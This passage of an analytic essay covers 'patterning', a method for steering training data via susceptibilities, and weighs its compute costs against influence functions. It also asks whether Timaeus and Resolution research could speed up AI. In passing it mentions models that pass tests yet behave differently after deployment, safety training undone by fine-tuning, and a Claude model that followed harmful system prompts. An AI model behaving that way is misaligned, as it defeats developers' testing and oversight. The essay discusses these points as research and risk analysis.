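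A developer can also reuse patterning weights measured on a smaller model. Weights from the nine-billion-parameter reward model worked on the 27-billion-parameter one. Measuring them on the smaller model took as much compute as about 44 training runs of the larger one, instead of 133. Measuring on the two-billion-parameter model would have reduced this to about ten. With a model 167 times smaller than the target, the ratio in the GPT-3 experiment with muP, scoring all the data would still take about 80% of the compute of the target's training run. Nobody knows whether patterning weights transfer between models that differ so much in size.

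None of these remedies, except perhaps the predictor, is enough on its own to score a whole pretraining collection with little compute. But a developer could combine them by measuring a sample on a small model, training a predictor on the results, and applying the predictor's weights for only part of the run.

### The older way to trace behaviour to data

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to calculate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. These functions serve nearly the same purpose as susceptibilities, and one version uses nearly the same calculation.

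Suppose a model has one parameter, and its total loss has curvature h at the minimum. If we give one example a little extra weight δ, and that example's loss has slope g there, the minimum moves by −δg/h. An observable with slope k then changes by −δkg/h. With many parameters, h becomes the Hessian, a table of curvatures with one row and one column per parameter, and dividing by h becomes multiplying by the inverse of that table.

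Applying this formula to neural networks raises two problems. First, the curvature is zero in a free direction, so the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces h with h + γ for some small γ. Second, the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. It has to fit the smaller matrices first, and it covers only certain types of layer, which don't include normalization layers.

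*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inversion with sampling. It calculates the same susceptibility that Wang and colleagues used on the reward model, apart from scaling and a correction for the average loss.

In the one-parameter model, the sampled parameter has variance 1/(h + γ), where h + γ is the damped curvature. The covariance between the observable and the example's loss is then kg/(h + γ), and its negative is the damped influence function. The two methods therefore agree as long as the slopes k and g describe well how the observable and the loss change. Kreer and colleagues show that the same relation holds with many parameters, where the sampled version adds terms for curvature and higher-order effects.

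These extra terms matter most when the observable is at a minimum. In the bracket experiment, the observables were the excess training losses around two solutions, where their slopes are close to zero. The classical formula would therefore give values near zero, while the sampled covariance still reflects how an example affects the curvature. In the reward model experiment, the observables were losses on a separate benchmark, whose slopes at the checkpoint are generally not zero, so a classical influence function might have found much the same weights.

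### Accuracy and speed compared

Kreer and colleagues tested both methods by retraining a small image classifier many times on random subsets of its data and checking how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian method did slightly better than EK-FAC on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both did better than two simpler methods, and EK-FAC took a fifth as long as the Bayesian method.

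When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the Bayesian method predicted less accurately than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. That difficulty would affect susceptibilities too.

On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. However, the test covered only 400 pieces of text and 18 prompts. EK-FAC spends much of its time on fitting, which takes the same time whether the developer then scores 400 texts or 400 million. The test also didn't compare accuracy at this scale, because retraining such large models many times would have cost too much.

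Steering a training run means scoring a great deal of text for a few targets, and this favours the classical method. After the fitting, it needs one gradient per training example, about as much work as training on that example. Rough costs, in terms of the model being trained, are:

| Method | Forward passes per example | Cost of scoring all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities for 16 heads | 19,200 | 6,400 training runs |
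| Susceptibilities for benchmark losses | 400 | 133 training runs |
| Classical influence, after fitting | about 3 | about 1 training run |
| A predictor 1% as large | 0.01 | 0.3% of a training run |

The Bayesian method has an advantage for studying individual tokens. Each forward pass gives the loss on every token in a context, so the draws show how all the tokens affect one another. Kreer and colleagues consider this impractical with classical methods, which would need a separate calculation for each token.

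Calculating influence takes less compute when there are only a few targets, as there usually are in patterning. The classical formula gives one direction in parameter space for each target, and a token's influence is the rate at which its loss changes along that direction. Running one forward pass with the parameters shifted slightly forward along the direction and another with them shifted slightly back, then comparing the losses, gives the influence of every token in a context.

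Classical methods can handle full pretraining datasets, but they can require a lot of storage. Kreer and colleagues describe TrackStar, a 2025 method that compresses the gradient of each training example and stores it for later searches. It has handled a model with eight billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text, and its index of compressed gradients can take up to 87 terabytes.

Influence functions can also steer training, and Wang and colleagues cite two examples. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) made a reward model more accurate by using influence functions to select preference pairs for removal. *Infusion* (Rosser and colleagues, 2026) uses EK-FAC to find small edits to training documents that produce a chosen behaviour after retraining, and the edits carry over to other architectures. Patterning contributes a way to set several targets at once and find one set of weights that balances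 them, but a developer could put classical influence scores into the same equation.

The missing experiment is to calculate classical influence scores for the Skywork pairs, put them through the patterning equation with the same targets, and retrain. If the results matched, there would be little reason to use a hundred times as much compute on susceptibilities. If susceptibilities gave clearly better results, that would be good evidence that the sampling used to estimate them captures something useful.

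### Choosing sources instead of single texts

Developers can adjust how much text comes from each source, such as websites, books or code, instead of scoring individual texts. *DoReMi* (Xie and colleagues, 2023), which Wang and colleagues also cite, sets weights for each source in pretraining. One approach is to train small proxy models on different mixtures and use the best mixture for the large run. Fifty proxies, each with 1% of the parameters and 1% of the text, would use 0.5% of the final run's compute.

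Gradient-based selection chooses individual training examples. The simplest version selects those whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradient on a target task, without correcting for curvature. Kreer and colleagues found this version less accurate than EK-FAC or their own method. *LESS* (Xia and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and Murfet cite, selects influential examples for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests.

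Wang and Murfet distinguish patterning, which aims at the model's internal structure, from data selection, which usually aims at a lower loss or a higher benchmark score. The difference matters for safety, but less to an engineer who only wants the higher score. It largely disappeared in the reward model experiment, because the targets were benchmark losses.

Choosing the mixture of data sources may still be the best use of susceptibilities in pretraining. A source's susceptibility is the average over its texts, so a random sample is enough to estimate it. Scoring 10,000 contexts from each of 20 sources at 400 draws would take 80 million forward passes, as much compute as training the same model on about 27 billion tokens.

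If the final run uses 10 trillion tokens, each proxy in the example above trains on 100 billion. Training and measuring a single proxy would take about as much compute as 1.3 proxy runs, instead of 50. The percolation experiment was a small version of this idea, with grid densities in place of sources.

The saving is real only if the measurements are accurate enough to choose a good mixture. Unlike proxy runs, they may be misleading about large changes. A developer could change the mixture in several steps and measure again after each, but this would use up part of the saving. Influence functions could estimate the same averages with even less compute, so susceptibilities would be worth using only if they were more accurate.

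### Who wants to steer training this way?

The method's developers wrote both patterning papers. Wang and Murfet were at Timaeus when they wrote the first, and the second paper's three authors were all at Resolution. Neither paper describes a commercial training run.

Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability tools, says in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that it is developing technology to steer model training. It calls this intentional design and names patterning as one of several inspirations. Murfet commented on the essay before publication. The essay is the company's account of its own aims, and being inspired by patterning doesn't mean that Goodfire uses susceptibilities or the LLC.

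Goodfire's main example works inside the training loop. A model trains on maths problems answered in pirate slang, so it learns the maths and the slang together. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the gradient into parts with recognizable meanings, aiming to let the developer keep the maths and discard the slang. Simply deleting the slang's direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem.

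Training already computes the gradient, so this kind of analysis needs no separate sampling. Goodfire expects most of the early benefits to come after pretraining, when the model already has meaningful internal parts. The compute that patterning requires is another reason to focus on that stage.

Goodfire also says that any interpretability method used during training has to save at least as much compute as it uses and fit into a tight time budget. By that standard, a measurement that adds 1% to a run's compute must save at least 1% elsewhere, unless the developer wants the change in behaviour enough to spend the extra compute. The induction experiment saved no compute, since the models trained on reweighted text had a higher test loss. The percolation models learned their chosen skill faster, but a fair comparison would include the compute used for the measurements that selected their data.

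## What have the researchers behind these methods said about speeding up AI?

The researchers have said since 2023 that their work could speed up AI and that they weigh this risk project by project, but they have said much less about how they weigh it. Murfet gave the fullest argument in 2024, and it depends mostly on whether AI progress will stall for lack of theory.

### The promise of October 2023

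When Timaeus announced its launch in October 2023, its founders wrote that fundamental progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could further accelerate AI capabilities in the medium term. They were asking other alignment researchers for advice, and they promised that by the end of their current research sprint they would have "institutional forms" in place to help them handle the risk.

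Timaeus's founders also worried that their outreach, meant to draw more scientists into alignment, might speed up AI. They answered that scientists would take an interest in alignment anyway as the dangers became more visible, so the open questions were when scientists would start to contribute and what they would work on. This argument doesn't cover what scientists might do with SLT once they had learned it.

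A commenter then asked about publishing, arguing that doing so by default seemed risky because interpretability might help someone build dangerously powerful systems long before anyone could direct a superintelligence. Timaeus replied that "our policy is not publish-by-default". It judged that its current projects carried no significant risk of this kind and said it would keep deciding project by project.

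It is hard to find out what became of the institutional forms. Timaeus doesn't mention them in its first progress report, from February 2024 (Timaeus, 2024), or in its report on the following year (Timaeus, 2025). In the first, it lists talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a public software package with notebooks to help newcomers use its techniques. In the second, it counts outreach to "scaling labs", the companies that train the largest models, as part of its mission, and plans to take its tools to models with tens, possibly hundreds, of billions of parameters.

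Timaeus may well have safeguards it hasn't made public, since an organization has some reason to keep its rules for withholding results private. But an outsider can't tell from these reports whether it has ever withheld anything, or what would make it do so. Nor do the talks suggest carelessness, because anyone who wants safer frontier models has to speak to the people who train them, even though those people would also use a cheaper way to train.

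### Murfet's argument about theory

In May 2024, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the objection to Murfet that a better theory of deep learning might be at least as useful for causing doom as for preventing it. He asked whether, if so, people who want to prevent doom should avoid it.

Murfet said he had discussed this at length with colleagues and people outside Timaeus and remained very uncertain. He and his colleagues favoured directions that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities, but he had no systematic way to compare the two. The comparison is hard partly because a given number of experiments yields a roughly predictable amount of insight, while one theoretical advance can explain a great many experiments at once. For that reason, he said his answer could look "extremely foolish" within six months.

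His argument depends on what separates current AI from dangerous AI. There may be no deep difference, and developers may get there by scaling up and tinkering. In that case SLT would add little danger, because the capabilities would arrive at about the same time without it.

Progress might instead stall, perhaps because current models can't represent some kind of reasoning that people do easily. Getting past this might take insight into architectures, training or data, and a theory of how data become structure inside a model could then help someone design a better architecture. Murfet saw this as the main way SLT could do harm. He said that if progress did stall and theory seemed likely to restart it, "we would have to reevaluate that trade-off".

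Filan pointed out that alignment might be stuck for want of theory as well, which gives four cases:

| | Capabilities need new theory | Capabilities don't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs new theory | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Work on theory |
| Alignment doesn't need it | Avoid theory | Compare how much theory speeds up each |

(For the bottom left, Filan proposed erasing linear algebra from the world, then took it back.)

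Murfet leans towards the top right. He said that capabilities have needed essentially no theory so far, while alignment has not gained tremendously from experiments. He thinks deep learning succeeded because it was in some sense easy, at least compared with the mathematics and physics he had worked on, and not because people were clever. He suspects this has led people to underestimate alignment. He would move away from the top right if the large AI companies made serious progress on the core problems of alignment by experiment while capabilities seemed blocked.

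He also said it would be extremely embarrassing to face doom and then learn that a fairly small number of people could have averted it by thinking hard for a few years. He thought they should try unless there was a very strong argument that trying is dangerous.

### Theory can help before anyone is stuck

Murfet's condition for reconsidering the work hasn't been met, because AI progress hasn't stalled. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. One benchmark is a narrow measure, and developers may have targeted this one, but such a large rise in eight months is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

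However, the argument assumes that theory either unblocks progress or hardly matters. Research can also speed up progress that is already happening, as work on scaling laws and muP did. Progress wasn't stalled in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues found a better way to split a compute budget and Yang and colleagues used theory to find a way to tune large models with less compute.

How much would that matter? Suppose a developer's compute doubles every year, and a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result by 10%. The developer reaches that result after

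log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 years

less waiting, or about eight weeks sooner. Ten such methods, if their savings multiply, would bring it forward by about a year and a half. If progress had stalled, a theory that ended the stall would bring later results forward by however long the stall would otherwise have lasted, which could be many years.

So Murfet is right that the plateau is the worse case. But eight weeks still matters if superintelligence is only a few years away, as Resolution's founders think it may be.

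Murfet could answer that where theory has helped, developers could often have made the same gains through experiment. Scaling laws are curves fitted to training runs, with little theory behind them. Zhou and colleagues got better benchmark results from a fitted learning rate than from muTransfer. If developers can get most of a gain by trial and error, publishing the theory behind it does less harm.

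An even better defence of SLT is that no patterning experiment has yet shown a net saving in compute, so a company that wanted to train a more capable model for less money would have little use for the method. This defence holds only while patterning needs a lot of compute, and its developers are trying to reduce the amount it needs.

### Alignment as a choice of data

In 2025 the researchers said more about why alignment needs theory than about the dangers of having it. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that developers already align models mostly by shaping their training data, which changes the structure inside a model only indirectly. Since developers will do this anyway, the researchers want them to understand what effects the data have.

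That suggests a reply to the worry about acceleration, although the paper doesn't put it this way. Better control of data should add more to safety than to capabilities, because developers can measure most capabilities and improve them by trial and error. Someone who wants a model to write better code can try ten data mixtures and keep the one that scores highest, without knowing why it works best. Trial and error doesn't work for alignment if two models pass every test and then behave differently after deployment. To tell them apart, the developer has to know how the data shaped their internals.

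The paper also has some evidence that alignment has more to gain than capabilities. It cites studies in which researchers easily undid a model's safety training with further fine-tuning, and interprets this as a sign that safety training makes only shallow changes. It also raises the concern that capabilities will hold up better than alignment when a model moves from training to real-world use.

In *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 interview with Murfet and Hoogland on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet used the Windrush scandal to illustrate how training can go wrong unnoticed. Britain had allowed people to settle without documents and later deported some of them. The state had never intended this, but front-line officials applied a simplified version of its policy. A model may likewise learn a simplified version of what its training data specify, and Murfet thinks this could be dangerous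 even when the data are right.

The host, Nathan Labenz, brought up a case in which Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset meant to teach Claude 4 how to respond to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The model followed such prompts until the company noticed the problem in testing and patched it. A developer who better understood what each dataset does might have caught the mistake during training.

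The reply doesn't fully answer the worry. Companies also want models that do well on tasks outside their benchmarks, so they would gain from knowing how training data affects generalization. And the first use of patterning on a large model targeted benchmark losses, which are as easy to measure as a coding score.

Murfet and Hoogland both expect alignment to start earlier in training, instead of being left to the final stages. That could make good behaviour harder to undo. It would also bring tools for controlling data into pretraining, where a model acquires most of its general abilities and a saving in compute is worth the most.

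### The steam engine

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to their programme: that alignment can do without theory, as capabilities have, and that nobody can understand neural networks deeply enough. They don't consider the objection that such understanding might speed up AI.

They answer the first objection with a historical comparison. Engineers developed the steam engine by tinkering, but as they pushed it to higher pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and engineers needed thermodynamics to run it safely. The same happened later with nuclear power, which depends on theory for its safety.

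In his 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland told the story in more detail. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, Parliament set up a committee on steam engine safety, which recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. People also wanted research into where the trend towards higher pressures and temperatures was heading, because they could see that it made engines more efficient. Hoogland said high-pressure engines were "far too valuable to give up".

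Thermodynamics is an awkward example for anyone who hopes a theory will be useful only for safety, because it explains both why boilers burst and how to get more work out of a ton of coal.

In the same talk, Hoogland said openly that "alignment techniques are capability techniques", and he wants to learn how to choose data "to put values and capabilities in systems rigorously in the way that we want". He didn't go on to discuss the risk that this dual use could speed up AI.

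On the podcast he compared current training to alchemy, with developers throwing the whole internet into a cauldron, stirring, and hoping they haven't mixed anything dangerous. He would like training to resemble industrial chemistry, where engineers know which reagents to add, at what concentration and when. In a chemical plant, that knowledge reduces waste as well as accidents. Murfet added that companies already tune their data mixtures very finely by experiment. This supports the view that capabilities can advance without the theory, but it also shows plenty of demand for a better method.

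### What the patterning papers discuss

Wang and Murfet devote an appendix of their January 2026 paper to applications, all of them in alignment. They suggest steering training away from undesirable solutions, as they did in the bracket experiment. They would also like to constrain a model's internal structure, for example by requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. The patterning equation would then give the change in the data that enforces the constraint.

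The researchers are cautious about how soon this could work. Somebody has to specify which structures are desirable, and nobody has yet shown that controlling them makes a large model safer. But the researchers don't discuss the risk that somebody could use the same equation to make a model more capable. Readers might expect a paragraph on that risk in a paper that sets out a general way to steer training, especially since Timaeus acknowledged it when it launched.

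In their September 2026 abstract, Wang and colleagues likewise present patterning as a way to remove biases, though weights that carry over between models would appeal to any company that wanted to save compute.

### Open publication, with a review

By June 2026 the stated default had changed. In its founding statement, Resolution says it will publish "openly and at a fast pace, subject to dual-use review", because this makes it easier to work with other organizations. Under Timaeus's policy the team decided project by project whether to publish, and now it publishes unless the review finds a reason not to. The difference may be small in practice, since both policies allow the team to hold a result back.

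The founders don't say in the statement who does the review, what the reviewers look for, or what happens to work that fails. For a method like patterning, the reviewers would presumably ask whether it lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss, and whether a company with no interest in safety would adopt it. They might also ask whether the team could publish the safety result without the part that helps capabilities. That would be very hard with patterning, because anyone who has the method can change the target.

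The founders also write that SLT would show when to intervene in training. They hope that scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, will help decide what behaviour to aim for.

This complicates the idea that better control of data serves safety first. A company that wants its model to write better code already knows what to aim for and has benchmarks to check the result. A safety researcher who wants a model to be honest in situations nobody has tested still has to work out what to ask for. Safety may have more to gain from this control in the long run, but capabilities researchers could use it sooner. That seems a good reason to develop control over data together with ways of working out what to ask for, as Resolution intends, and perhaps to publish the work on control more slowly if it gets far ahead.

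### The grant and its limits

Resolution has far more money than Timaeus did. Timaeus started in 2023 with a budget of about $145,000 and had around $2.5 million for 2025. Resolution has since announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs.

In the same announcement, Resolution says it plans to buy computing for AI-assisted theoretical work and for small and medium experiments, but will do "no large training runs!" It therefore won't build frontier models itself, which would be the most direct way to speed up AI.

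The limit does nothing to prevent training-practice spillover, which is other people's use of a published method, because small experiments can be enough to cause it. If a patterning result carried over from a small model to a large one, as learning rates do under muP, it would be just as useful to a company as one Resolution had found at full scale.

The founders hope that companies will use their work. They note in their founding statement that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has affected how deep learning works at the frontier, and they want to change that, for instance by improving post-training. Their methods can make companies' models safer only if companies adopt them, and that adoption would probably also speed up AI somewhat.

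### Worries from other safety researchers

One safety researcher used grokking as an example of how interpretability could backfire. Neel Nanda had worked out how a small network groks. The researcher imagined that this might help people understand fast generalization, and that others might build on the insight to train models that learn faster.

Nanda replied that this was the kind of interpretability work that worried him least, because it was specific to toy models, far from the frontier, and any effect on capabilities would probably be indirect and diffuse. He guessed that its benefits for alignment were minor to moderate and strongly outweighed the risk. The other researcher agreed that the work was clearly good on balance, and had only wanted a concrete example of a trade-off worth making.

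Nanda's defence also applies to most SLT research on grokking. Cullen and colleagues, for instance, measured how the LLC rises and falls as a network groks, but didn't try to make grokking happen sooner. The defence applies less well to patterning, which produces data weights that a developer can use directly in training, so nobody has to turn the insight into a method first. In the percolation experiment, researchers used susceptibilities to choose data that made a model learn a skill faster, which is the last step in the chain the critic described, though on a synthetic problem.

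The other worry comes from inside Resolution and concerns automated research more than SLT. The organization recently took on a team for agent foundations, which develops basic theory for understanding minds. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that as the team decided to join, he worried that Resolution's focus on automating alignment research might lead it to contribute to AI capabilities and so reduce the time left. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing capabilities and avoid research that might improve general-purpose ones. But he adds that joining is not a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else Resolution does. He considers work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research.

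Resolution's founding statement partly supports his guess. Much of the automation it describes is mundane: prompts for existing coding agents, software tests, and tools that let one model check another's work. But the founders also write about research taste, a scientist's judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They plan to collect data from human experts "so that models climb up to higher levels of taste themselves".

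A model with better research taste would be better at alignment research, and very likely at capabilities research too. If Resolution does speed up AI, improving models' research taste seems a more direct route than the LLC or susceptibilities. Gillen says the organization plans to publish some of its future discussions with the team about these disagreements.
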